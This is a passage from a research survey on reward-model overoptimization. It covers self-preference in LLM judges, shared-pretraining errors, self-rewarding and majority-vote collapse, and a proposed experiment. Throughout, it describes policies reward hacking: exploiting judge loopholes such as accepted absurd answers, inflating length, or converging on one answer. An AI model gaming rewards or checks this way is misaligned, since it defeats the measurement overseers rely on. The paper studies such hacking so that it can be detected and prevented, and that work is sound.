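Models also tend to favour their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to choose between news summaries they had written and summaries by people or the other models. Two models comparing the same pair of summaries cannot both be right to prefer their own, so the researchers could detect self-preference without human ratings. All three models showed self-preference, most strongly against human summaries. However, Llama 2's choices were unreliable, since 89% changed when the researchers swapped the order of the summaries.

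GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others 73.5% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries better, the models' preference for those summaries rose roughly in proportion. The researchers suspect that recognition causes the preference but acknowledge that the correlation does not prove it.

Self-preference need not make a judge easier to exploit. Wang's training method compares each response with others that the same policy wrote to the same problem. If a judge adds a bonus b to everything the policy writes, each comparison becomes

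(r + b) − (average reward + b) = r − average reward

and the bonus disappears. It matters only if some of the policy's responses look more like the judge's own writing than others do, in which case training may favour that style. The bonus does not cancel when a judge compares different models, or when it labels pairs in which only one response is the policy's. Self-preference is therefore a more obvious threat to evaluations and to mixed preference data than to training on a single policy's responses.

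### Reward models with the same pretraining

Prompted judges from different families differ in their data, architecture and later training at once. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, isolated one of these differences in trained reward models. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same human preference labels, again changing only the seed.

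The 25 reward models of each size were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But when one was used to pick the best of several responses, reward models from the same pretrained network scored that response higher than reward models from other networks did. Sharing a pretrained network therefore led reward models to overrate the same responses, even though the networks differed only by chance. The difference remained at the largest size, 3 billion parameters.

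An evaluator built from the same pretrained network as the reward model will therefore miss some of the hacking, and an evaluator trained on the same labels can also miss it. Eisenstein and colleagues found more hacking when they judged the trained policies with a prompted PaLM 2 model, which had not seen the preference data, than when they used a larger T5 reward model trained on that data.

Ensembles also worked better when their reward models came from different pretrained networks. On summaries of Reddit posts, the responses that a single reward model ranked best beat the starting policy's responses 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble of five reward models from one pretrained network and 90% for an ensemble from five networks. During reinforcement learning, ensembles from different networks also had the fewest cases in which the proxy reward rose while the evaluator's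 score fell.

All five reward models still gave high scores to some hacks. Policies trained to be helpful wrote lists in about half of their responses, although lists made up only about 8% of the preference data. Other policies doubled the length of their summaries, while policies trained to be factual wrote short summaries with few numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction when responses move far from their training data. The five reward models had also learned from the same labels and the same kind of text.

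These experiments varied how closely the reward models were related to each other, not to the policy. The policies were a publicly available T5 model and a small PaLM 2 model, and neither came from the same pretraining run as a reward model. The experiments show that starting from the same network causes reward models to share errors, so it is plausible that a reward model would also share errors with a policy that started from the same network. They did not test whether the policy would then exploit that reward model more easily.

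## Self-rewarding loops and majority-vote rewards

When one network both writes answers and judges them, every training update that changes its answers also changes its judgments. This can help, because a policy that learns more about a task may also get better at recognizing good answers. But if training teaches the policy something wrong, its next labels may be worse, and the mistake can grow. In the experiment that separates these effects most clearly, a first round of partly wrong labels did little harm. Quality fell steeply only when the policy trained on those labels then judged its own answers.

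Training can also reward a policy for agreeing with its own majority answer or for being confident. These rewards mostly reinforce the answers the policy already tends to give, and long training on many problems can leave it giving nearly the same answer to all of them. Training a reward model once and then freezing it should prevent some of these failures, but it also leaves the reward model's mistakes uncorrected.

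### Training a policy on its own grades

Yuan and colleagues began with Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written responses to instructions and 1,630 examples of grading. A model had written the grading examples, but the researchers kept only those that ranked responses in the same order as people had. Human judgment therefore shaped the judge before self-rewarding began. Each round then had four steps:

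1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The policy writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The same policy grades each response from 0 to 5. It does this three times, and the researchers average the grades.
4. The responses with the highest and lowest grades become a preference pair, and the policy trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO).

Over two rounds, the policy's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. The grades it gave also agreed better with human rankings. It did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, which suggested to the researchers that the training mainly helped it use knowledge it already had.

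These results provide little evidence about overoptimization. Training lasted only two rounds, and the researchers used Claude 2 to compare successive checkpoints and decide when to stop. This outside judge could have ended a round before quality fell very far. Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off eventually.

### Measuring how well a policy judges itself

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, looked for a measure that would show when self-rewarding works. They defined self-reward fidelity as the average of

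1 − |o(x, y) − r(x, y)|

over the answers y that the current policy writes. Here r is the policy's own reward and o is the reward from an oracle, a judge that the experiment treats as correct. Both lie between 0 and 1. If the verdicts are simply yes or no, fidelity is the share of answers on which the policy and the oracle agree.

The oracle was GPT-5, so fidelity means agreement with GPT-5, and any mistake that GPT-5 shares with the policy counts as a correct judgment. GPT-5 also provided the gold reward, called answer quality. In the main experiments, the policy answered questions from a safety dataset and then judged whether each answer was safe.

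A judge can have high fidelity without being useful. Before training, GPT-5 approved 89.9% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B, and the model's fidelity as a judge was 84.8%. A judge that approved everything would have scored higher, at 89.9%, but the policy could not have learned from it because it would never have preferred one answer to another. Fidelity is better for tracking one judge over time than for choosing between judges.

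Estimating fidelity takes fairly few oracle labels. In one test, the full evaluation gave a fidelity of 91.1%. Estimates from 32 labels had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, which fell to 1.1 points with 256 labels.

### Changing the first labels

To vary fidelity without changing the model, Zhu and colleagues flipped some of Llama-3.1-8B's labels before its first round of training. Flipping 15% of the labels that agreed with GPT-5, for example, lowered fidelity from 84.8% to

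0.85 × 84.8% ≈ 72.1%

They also raised fidelity by correcting some of the wrong labels. The policy then trained for three rounds with DPO.

With the original labels, the policy's answer quality rose from 89.9% to 92.2%, and its fidelity rose to 91.1%. Correcting wrong labels raised quality to as much as 95.6%. When fidelity started at 80.6%, quality hardly changed over the three rounds. When fidelity started at 72.1%, quality fell by 13.3 percentage points, and when it started at 17.0%, quality fell to 11.6%.

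The last result is unsurprising. At 17.0% fidelity, about five labels in six are wrong, so training teaches the policy to prefer worse answers. The result at 72.1% fidelity is more informative because most of those labels were right.

The fidelity needed for improvement depends on the model and the task. Llama-3.2-3B started at 71.8% fidelity, and with its labels unchanged, its answer quality fell from 88.6% to 45.4%. It improved only when the researchers corrected at least about 30% of its wrong labels, which raised its fidelity to 80% or more. On general knowledge questions, Qwen3-4B started at 89.4% fidelity and its answer quality rose from 62.4% to 69.6%, while the Llama models became worse judges during training. Zhu and colleagues also found that changes to the training prompts alone can make self-rewarding collapse.

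### Freezing the judge

Wrong labels would harm a policy even if its judge never changed. To separate this harm from the effect of a changing judge, Zhu and colleagues ran the label-flipping experiment in two versions. Both had the same first round, with the same prompts, answers and flipped labels. In later rounds, one version used the current policy as the judge and the other used a frozen copy of the original model. Both policies kept training on new answers.

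The table gives changes in answer quality in percentage points. The first-round figures are the total change under the live judge minus the later change.

| Initial fidelity | Change in the first round | Further change with a live judge | Further change with a frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +1.9 | −1.6 | About 0 |
| 76.3% | +1.1 | −7.2 | About 0 |
| 72.1% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

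At 72.1%, the flipped labels lowered answer quality by only half a point in the round that used them. Nearly all the damage came later, and only with the live judge. At 17.0%, the first round did a lot of harm by itself, but the live judge made the outcome much worse. Final answer quality was 11.6% with the live judge and about 54% with the frozen one.

The first round trained the policy only on pairs of answers, but this changed the weights it also used for judging. Another experiment supports this explanation. Zhu and colleagues estimated which part of each update would change the model's verdicts on 16 fixed examples, and removed half of that part. With the same labels, Llama-3.2-3B's final answer quality was then 84.4% instead of 45.4%.

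But in the main comparison, the researchers flipped labels only in the first round, so from the second round on, the frozen version used the original, fairly reliable judge. The result shows that a policy can withstand a bad round if a good judge takes over, but not that a frozen judge is safe if it keeps making the same mistakes. The flips were also random, whereas a real judge makes consistent mistakes.

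When no labels were flipped, freezing the judge made little difference. Final answer quality was 92.2% with the live judge and 91.5% with the frozen one, much as Rentschler and Roberts found only a small difference on school mathematics. The live judge became more accurate, but this hardly improved the answers. A live judge therefore seems to matter most when the early labels are poor.

### Rewards from votes and confidence

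A policy can also produce a reward without judging its answers explicitly. To compute a majority-vote reward, researchers sample several solutions to a problem and treat the most common final answer as correct. Solutions with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Confidence rewards instead use the policy's probabilities. One of them, self-certainty, measures how far the policy's next-word predictions are from treating every word as equally likely.

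Explicit self-grading can be close to a confidence reward. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, models a policy's grade for a response as the response's log-probability under the current policy. This leaves out a possible advantage of explicit grading: the policy may detect an error when it rereads an answer to which it had assigned a high probability.

He and colleagues show that rewards of this kind sharpen what the policy already believes. Suppose the majority answer has probability p, and training uses a KL penalty of strength τ. The best policy for the majority-vote reward gives that answer the probability

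p · e^(1/τ) / (p · e^(1/τ) + 1 − p)

With τ = 1, training multiplies the odds of the majority answer by 2.72. Suppose that on each of two questions, the policy gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. The majority answer is right on the first question and wrong on the second. If the KL penalty in each round is relative to the policy at the end of the previous round, the chance of a correct answer changes as follows.

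| Question | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer is right | 60% | 80% | 92% | 97% |
| Majority answer is wrong | 40% | 20% | 8% | 3% |

Real updates go only part of the way toward these values, but in the same direction.

Sharpening can still raise accuracy considerably. If 70% of the questions are like the first and 30% are like the second, accuracy starts at 54% and approaches 70% as the policy learns to always give its majority answer. The policy gains 16 percentage points without learning the answer to any question its majority vote got wrong.

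He and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, using a reward based on the probability of the response. The policy's preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, training only raised the policy's confidence in its original preferred answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

This account explains why accuracy rises and why it has a ceiling, but it does not fully explain a later collapse. In the example, accuracy would settle at 70%, and it could fall far below that only if the majority answers changed.

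### When every problem gets the same answer

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed such a change in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using majority votes among 32 solutions to each problem as the reward. On two sets of mathematics problems, the policy reached about the same peak accuracy on new problems as one trained on the correct answers. On DAPO, a larger and harder set of about 17,400 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. Accuracy also collapsed on one of the smaller sets when training continued longer.

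As accuracy fell, the reward and the KL divergence suddenly rose. The policy had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. If all 32 solutions give the same answer, they all earn the full reward, even if it is unrelated to the question. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training.

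Other experiments suggest collapse is common. He et al. combined the most stable settings they could find for majority-vote training, but accuracy still collapsed after about 1,000 steps. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that prolonged training with majority votes or self-certainty failed for every model tested except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. That model stayed stable on mathematics with majority votes but collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty.

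Explicit checking did better on a task where checking is easy. He et al. trained small Qwen3 models on puzzles that ask for an arithmetic expression with a given value, and rewarded the models according to their own verdicts on their answers. The rewards became less accurate around step 200 as the policy began to exploit mistakes in the checking, but their accuracy then recovered and the policy kept improving. Checking an expression takes only arithmetic, so this result may not carry over to tasks where judging an answer is as hard for the policy as writing one.

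### Why more problems can make training less stable

He and colleagues found that training with majority-vote rewards became less stable as the number of problems increased, although more training data usually makes a reward model harder to exploit. They trained the same policy on 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps of 32 problems each. Training remained stable with up to 128 problems, but reward hacking occurred with 512 or more. In three repetitions, training never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512.

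A policy may be able to memorize answers to a few problems without changing much elsewhere. After 600 steps, the KL divergence was only 0.057 nats with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. In another run with 32 problems, nearly all the majority answers were wrong, but accuracy on separate mathematics tests still improved. Training on one problem can therefore affect the answers to others, an effect missing from the account of sharpening one question at a time.

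Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the effect of dataset size through this connection between problems. In Ding's mathematical model, every problem has two possible answers, "yes" and "no". Some parameters affect only one problem, while a shared parameter moves all of them toward "yes" or all of them toward "no". With three samples per problem, the average push toward a problem's preferred answer is

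p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the probability of that answer. The push is zero at 50%, strongest at about 79%, and zero again at 100%.

Suppose half of the problems favour "yes" and half favour "no", all with 60% probability. Each problem's push on the shared parameter is 0.048, and the pushes cancel. If chance then moves every problem slightly toward "yes", the first half might favour "yes" at 65%, with a push of 0.068, and the second half might favour "no" at only 55%, with a push of 0.025. The shared parameter then moves further toward "yes", which increases the imbalance.

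If the problems had started at 90%, the same kind of shift would correct itself, because the push toward "no" at 85% (0.089) is larger than the push toward "yes" at 95% (0.043). A shared shift can therefore grow only while many problems are undecided. In a larger training set, each problem gets a smaller share of the updates and stays undecided for longer, while the shared parameter receives a push from every problem in every batch.

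The model predicts a collapse above roughly

N = 2.6 / (λ² · log(0.096/F₀))

problems. Here λ is the strength of the shared parameter's effect on each problem, F₀ is the initial push, and 0.096 is the largest possible push. Ding obtained the constant 2.6 from simulations. With λ = 0.1 and an initial probability of 62%, the formula gives about 510 problems, and the simulations gave 536. Doubling λ cuts the prediction to about 130. These numbers resemble the threshold that He and colleagues found only because of the choice of λ, which Ding did not measure in a language model.

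Ding also trained a small Transformer to decide which of two groups of digits had the larger sum. The network never collapsed when its design removed the shared direction, and it collapsed again when Ding put a strong one back. This is good evidence for the mechanism in that network, but Ding did not test a pretrained language model. Predictions based on measurements of the network before training also underestimated how often it would collapse, and were no more accurate than always predicting a collapse.

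### Do wrong votes cancel out?

A wrong majority vote may do less harm than the two-question example suggests. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) points out that each training update combines many problems. At practical batch sizes, a problem's own contribution to the update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the policy's output on that problem. A wrong vote therefore matters mainly if it pushes the policy in the same direction as other wrong votes.

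They compared the updates that different rewards would produce from the same responses. The table gives the estimated cosine between each reward's average update and the one based on correct answers. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. Sampling error can push estimates slightly above 1.

| Reward | Cosine with the correct update |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.997 |
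| Correct labels, 20% flipped at random | 1.011 |
| Correct labels, 20% flipped according to response length | 0.287 |
| Correct labels, about 30% flipped according to response length | −0.129 |
| An existing reward model | 0.982 |

Random label flips, as in AlpacaFarm, weaken the training signal without changing its direction. Flipping 20% of the labels shrinks the expected update to 60% of its original size. Flips based on length all push the policy toward the same kind of response, so a larger batch does not cancel them.

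Wilson and colleagues also saw corrections that sharpening the model's answers to a single question could not produce. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 difficult test problems. After 20 updates with majority-vote rewards on other problems, its majority answer was right on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as resampling without training would have corrected.

However, nearly identical update directions did not lead to equally good policies. After those 20 updates, majority-vote accuracy on a standard mathematics test had risen from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% for a policy trained on correct answers. The errors in successive updates also shared a small common component, so they accumulated slightly faster than independent errors would. In Ding's model, too, errors are dangerous when they push many problems in the same direction. The study covers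 only early training, so its results are compatible with a later collapse.

### Freezing a reward model instead

A reward model that is trained once and then frozen cannot become less accurate on a given answer as the policy changes, so it avoids the feedback that caused most of the later damage in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues. A collapse in self-rewarding training is therefore weak evidence that a frozen unsupervised reward model, like the one behind the Claude assistant, would be easy to exploit.

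Freezing the reward model should also prevent the collapse that Ding describes. Suppose the labels in Ding's model stayed fixed at each problem's initial majority answer. The push toward a label would be p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the labelled answer. After a shared shift toward "yes", p might be 65% on problems labelled "yes" and 55% on those labelled "no", giving pushes of 0.228 and 0.248. The net push would then be toward "no", which would restore the balance. A policy could no longer earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every problem, unless the frozen reward model scored that answer highly.

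Sharpening carries over from live majority votes to a reward model trained on a base model's votes. He et al. derived it by assuming that each problem's majority answer stays the same throughout training. Under that assumption, live votes and votes collected at the start give identical labels. The reward model will therefore tend to favour the base model's usual answers, including the wrong ones.

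Freezing labels can also make them less useful. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the frozen base model were nearly as accurate as votes from the current policy, but reproduced far less of the update that correct answers would give. They recommend using the current policy's votes because the errors in those votes are less likely to push the policy in a common direction. The existing reward model they tested had errors that shared a direction, but its cosine of 0.982 means they barely turned the update at the start of training. A frozen reward model repeats such errors at every step, so a policy trained against it for long enough may move toward the responses where the errors are largest.

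## What the experiments have in common and a design that would decide

No experiment has taken two policies from different families and optimized each against two reward models, one built from its own judgments and one from the other policy's. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether a reward model that holds up well under optimization suits its policy in particular or is a good reward model in general. The table lists the main experiments. For a prompted judge, the network that gives the score is the judge itself.

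| Experiment | Source of labels or verdicts | Network that gives the score | Frozen or live | Gold measure | Did optimization go past a peak in quality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | People | Same kind as the policy | Frozen | People | Yes |
| Gao and colleagues | 6B reward model | GPT-3-style models of many sizes | Frozen | The same 6B model | Yes |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | People | Policy's starting network | Frozen | People | Yes |
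| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | GPT-4 | Policy's starting network | Frozen | GPT-4 | No |
| Coste and colleagues | 7B reward model | Much smaller models | Frozen | The same 7B model | Yes, with flipped labels |
| *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* | Policy's base model, or people | Policy's base model | Frozen | Larger Claude reward model | Not tested |
| Gadetsky and colleagues | Larger related model, or benchmark | One network for both | Frozen | Known answers | In four of six runs |
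| *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* | Preference data, then its own rankings | Separate network plus the policy's hidden states | Live | GPT-4 | No peak shown |
| Prasad and colleagues | Gemini | Probes on the policy's starting network | Frozen | Gemini | No |
| Rentschler and Roberts | Policy, or other models | The judge | Both | Known answers | Yes |
| Wang | Qwen, Llama and OLMo judges | The judge | Frozen | Known answers | Accuracy fell under weak judges without a clear rise first |
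| Zhu and colleagues | Policy | The judge | Both | GPT-5 | Quality fell when early labels were poor |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Policy's majority vote | None | Live | Known answers | Yes |

Some experiments came close to making the missing comparison. Wang used judges from three families but only Qwen policies. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* had Qwen and Llama policies but no Llama judge. *Grad2Reward* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on its own judgments and on those of larger Qwen and Llama judges, and its own judgments worked nearly as well as the larger judges'. Because there was only one policy, we can't tell whether the small judge suited that policy in particular or whether any judge of its size would have worked as well.

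Most of the comparisons also changed something besides the source of the labels:

- Accuracy. A labeller that is right more often produces a better reward model for every policy.
- Label noise. GPT-4's labels in AlpacaFarm were more consistent than the human ones. Equal error rates would not settle the matter, because the kind of error counts too. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, randomly flipping up to 30% of correct labels left the direction of the training update unchanged.
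- Amount of data. Model labels are cheap, so developers tend to use more of them.
- Backbone, the pretrained network from which a reward model starts.
- An evaluator that shares errors with the reward model, which hides part of the gap.
- Co-evolution. A live judge changes with the policy, so its later verdicts depend on what training has already done.

### Accuracy is a poor guide to the trained policy

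The obvious remedy is to compare reward models of equal accuracy, but that leaves a lot uncontrolled. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* describes a test with ten reward models, all built on Llama 3 8B and trained on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each served in turn as the gold reward while the other nine served as proxies. For each pair, the researchers calculated

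(gain in gold reward from optimizing the proxy) / (gain in gold reward from optimizing the gold model itself)

If optimizing the gold model adds 2 points and optimizing the proxy adds 1.5, the ratio is 0.75. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy therefore helps predict the result, but proxies with similar accuracy often led to quite different policies.

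Overoptimization also differed between the gold models. As n increased, gold reward hardly fell under any proxy when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, but fell under nearly all of them when it was trained with 15% of labels flipped.

Razin and colleagues found an even weaker link in their main experiment. The gain in gold reward after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, 0.83 with the variance of the reward over those responses, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from a few reward models, one of which the researchers deliberately made perfectly accurate but with very little variance in its rewards.

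They also proved that which reward model is better can depend on the policy. Suppose y and z are equally good responses, and one reward model gives a high score only to y and another only to z. A policy that sometimes writes y but almost never z learns quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes writes z but almost never y. The proof concerns the speed of learning, but exploitation could depend on the pairing of policy and reward model in the same way.

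### Predicting which mistakes a policy will exploit

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this for exploitation directly. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on mathematics problems against seven judges, most of which accepted some absurd answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For each kind of absurd answer they calculated its exposure before training:

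exposure = responses per training step × how often the policy writes it × how often the judge accepts it

The policy almost never wrote such answers by itself (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the researchers first fine-tuned it on data containing 14 kinds of them in varying amounts. It then learned to exploit its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The kind it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six and the highest frequency in only two.

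In one comparison of two related judges, the policy exploited the more accurate one more often on hard problems. It exploited the judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs and the judge with 93.3% accuracy in one. The more accurate judge accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

These were crude exploits that the researchers had planted, and exposure predicted only which one appeared first. In several runs, another kind of answer, which the judge accepted more often, later became dominant. Persuasive wrong solutions are also much harder to classify and count than these exploits.

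Still, differences in exposure could make a policy's own labels matter even when the reward models are equally accurate. Suppose policy A makes a certain mistake in 2% of its responses and policy B in 0.2%. A reward model built from A's judgments accepts the mistake 60% of the time, and one built from B's accepts it 20% of the time. With 256 responses per step, policy A's exposure is 3.1 under its own reward model and 1.0 under B's. In the main runs, no kind of answer with an exposure below 1.9 took hold. If policy B makes a different mistake with these numbers reversed, the two reward models can be equally accurate overall, yet each would be dangerous mainly to the policy whose judgments it was built from.

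### Two policies, three sources of labels and two backbones

A decisive experiment would vary the policy, the labels and the backbone separately:

1. Choose two policies, A and B, from different developers and of similar ability.
2. Have both write responses to the same prompts. Then have A's base model, B's base model and people label the same pairs of responses.
3. Train a reward model on each set of labels from each policy's backbone, which gives six reward models, and freeze them.
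4. Optimize both policies against all six, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, until gold reward has clearly begun to fall or the computing budget runs out.
5. Score the results with known answers, or with fresh judgments from people who did not label the training data.

Timed reading questions like those Wen and colleagues used would be a good task. People make mistakes on them, so human labels would contain errors, but the correct answers are known.

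The prompts need to be about equally hard for both policies. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on problems that the policy rarely solved. Their training method scores each response by how many standard deviations its reward is from the average for eight responses to the same problem. An exploit scores 2.5 if it is the only one of the eight accepted, but 0.54 if it is one of six accepted. If A solved many more of the problems than B, A would have less to gain from exploits under any reward model.

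The experiment should match the reward models' accuracy on pairs pooled from both policies. Suppose A's reward model correctly ranks 70% of A's pairs and 80% of B's, while B's reward model correctly ranks 80% of A's and 70% of B's. With equal numbers of pairs from each policy, both models are 75% accurate overall, but each is still less accurate on its own policy's pairs, which is the difference the experiment studies. Matching accuracy separately on each policy's pairs would remove that difference. One way to match pooled accuracy is to train each reward model on several amounts of data and compare the gaps at a common accuracy. The experiment should also report the results for equal amounts of data.

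The scores also need a common scale. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), when the scores of a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs were read as probabilities, they predicted 90% correct where the true rate was 47%. Researchers could convert each reward model's score into a probability of being correct, using the same set of known answers for all six. The gap would be the predicted share of correct answers minus the actual share.

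The experiment should compare the policies at equal KL divergence and over a long run. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites forecasts of how training would respond to controlled changes in a reward model. The forecasts ranked the changes correctly for the first 30 steps but in reverse order by step 200. Every measurement of the gap should also use the same sampling settings. After 50 steps in two of Wang's settings, accuracy on randomly sampled answers had risen by 13 and 23 percentage points, but accuracy on the policies' most likely answers had barely changed, because training had mostly made the policies give their usual answers more often.

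### Measuring the interaction

Let R_A be the reward model built from A's judgments and R_B the one built from B's, and let gap(A, R_B) be the gap between proxy and gold reward when policy A trains against R_B. The quantity of interest is the interaction

I = [gap(A, R_A) − gap(A, R_B)] − [gap(B, R_A) − gap(B, R_B)]

A positive value means that policies exploit their own reward models more than the other's, and a negative value means that they exploit them less. Suppose R_A is the better reward model, with a gap of 10 percentage points against 20 for R_B, and that a policy gains 6 extra points against its own:

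| Policy | Gap under R_A | Gap under R_B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 20 | −4 |
| B | 10 | 26 | −16 |

From an experiment with policy A alone, we would wrongly conclude that the policy's own reward model is harder to exploit, when R_A is just better. The interaction is −4 − (−16) = 12, which is twice the 6 extra points because both policies contribute.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* compares judges in this way, but does not test kinship between judge and policy. For each pair of judges, it takes the correct answers that only one judge rejected and checks whether policies trained with that judge refused those questions more than policies trained with the other. This difference of differences was 23 percentage points at the strictest threshold, where it was positive in 43 of 44 pairs, and 3 points at the default threshold. Because both judges graded the same questions,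 a policy's general uncertainty cancelled out.

An interaction can also appear only because of the scale on which the gaps are measured. If B doubles every gap, so that A has gaps of 10 and 20 and B has gaps of 20 and 40, then I = −10 − (−20) = 10, although neither policy has any special relation to its own reward model. This interaction disappears on a logarithmic scale. The convincing pattern would be a crossover, because no change of scale can remove it. In a crossover, each policy has the larger gap under its own reward model, or each has the smaller one.

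With six reward models, researchers can calculate the interaction once for labels, holding the backbone fixed, and once for backbones, holding the labels fixed. If R_A and R_B differed in both, a label effect of 6 points and a backbone effect of −6 would add up to zero. The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Interaction with labels | Interaction with backbone | Other difference |
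|---|---|---|---|
| A policy's labels repeat its own mistakes | Positive | None | None |
| A policy's labels are most reliable on its own responses | Negative | None | None |
| Shared pretraining gives the policy and reward model the same mistakes | None | Positive | None |
| A network learns best from its own labels | None | None | Smaller gaps for both policies when labels and backbone match |
| Language models share most of their mistakes | None | None | Larger gaps for both policies with model labels than with human labels |
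| Only accuracy, size and data matter | None | None | None |

Internal Coherence Maximization supports the fourth explanation most directly. If that explanation is right, a developer could benefit from unsupervised labels even if the interaction with the policy were zero.

### How many problems and runs

A share near one half, measured on 200 problems, has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5/200) ≈ 0.035

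which agrees with the 0.033 to 0.035 that Wang reports for accuracy on 200 problems. The interaction combines four such measurements, so its standard error is twice as large, about 0.07. With 200 problems, an interaction would have to be about 20 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 1,600 problems, the standard error falls to 0.025 and the detectable interaction to 7 points.

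Using the same problems in all four cells makes comparisons between cells more precise, because problems that are hard in one cell tend to be hard in the others. If the results for a problem have a correlation of ρ between cells, the standard error of a comparison is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5, 800 shared problems give the same precision as 1,600 independent problems per cell.

Variation between training runs is the larger problem. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, five Gemma runs that differed only in their random seed ended with gaps of between 37 and 63 percentage points between acceptance and accuracy. Their standard deviation was about 12 points, and little of that came from the limited number of test problems. With s runs per cell, this variation alone gives the interaction a standard error of

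2 × 0.12/√s

or 0.11 with five runs and 0.05 with 25. No number of test problems can reduce it. Averaging the label interaction over both backbones halves the number of runs needed, to about 12 per cell. The full design has 12 cells (two policies and six reward models), so it would need about 144 reinforcement learning runs.

That is a lot, but feasible for small policies. The 814 runs with the two main policies in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* took about 2,160 hours on inexpensive L4 graphics processors, or under three hours each. Those answers were only a few words long, and longer ones would take more time. The estimate of 12 points is rough because it comes from only five runs.

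The effect could be too small to detect with a standard error of 0.05. In the same trivia experiments, exploits specific to one judge mostly disappeared on new questions, leaving an effect of 3 points. The experiment should therefore measure the gap on the training prompts as well as on new ones.

### Cheaper partial tests

The best-of-n half of the design needs no policy training. Each policy generates 1,000 responses to each problem, and all six reward models score the same pool. With 1,600 problems, that makes 3.2 million responses, which also provide the results for every smaller n. The computing demands that kept Rentschler and Roberts from running the full grid of policies and judges hardly matter here. However, the best of 1,000 is only about 5.9 nats from the starting policy, which may be too little to reveal overoptimization with either reward model.

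Researchers can also use a second reward model, R_B, to rescore responses that the first, R_A, has already selected. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes experiments in which one reward model guided the policy's output and a different one evaluated it. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a DeepSeek judge rescored a Qwen policy that had been trained with a Qwen judge. If R_B also gives high scores to the bad responses that R_A selected, the two share those mistakes.

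Wang used a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge to rescore wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled the Llama judge, with fooled fractions of 0.05 and −0.18 for the two policies. The fractions were 0.07 to 0.36 for answers that had fooled the larger Qwen judges. This is much less transfer than when a Qwen judge graded the Gemma policy's answers, so how much the errors of different model families overlap seems to vary with the setup. Rescoring also can't reveal mistakes that a policy would have learned from R_B but did not learn from R_A.

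Another option is to rephrase the policies' solutions. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), training raised a policy's average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing its solutions lowered the reward to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain depended on wording. The rest did not reflect improvement either, since accuracy stayed near zero. Rephrasing both policies' solutions and scoring them with both reward models would show whether a policy's advantage against its own reward model comes mainly from a shared style.

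### Objections to the design

Matching accuracy may remove the effect the experiment is meant to isolate. If a policy's own labels are worse because they repeat its mistakes, the reward model trained on them will be less accurate, and adding data to match accuracy would offset that harm. Pooling the pairs from both policies reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. Comparing the matched results with results from equal amounts of data would show how much of the effect is due to differences in accuracy. The equal-data comparison is also more useful to a developer choosing between labellers on a fixed budget.

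The gold measure also has errors. Human judges may favour long or confident answers, and a reward model trained on human labels may reward the same traits, even if different people provided the labels. Giving the judges more time and access to the evidence should reduce this bias. Errors that affect every cell equally cancel in the interaction, but a bias toward long answers would not cancel if only one combination of policy and reward model produced such answers.

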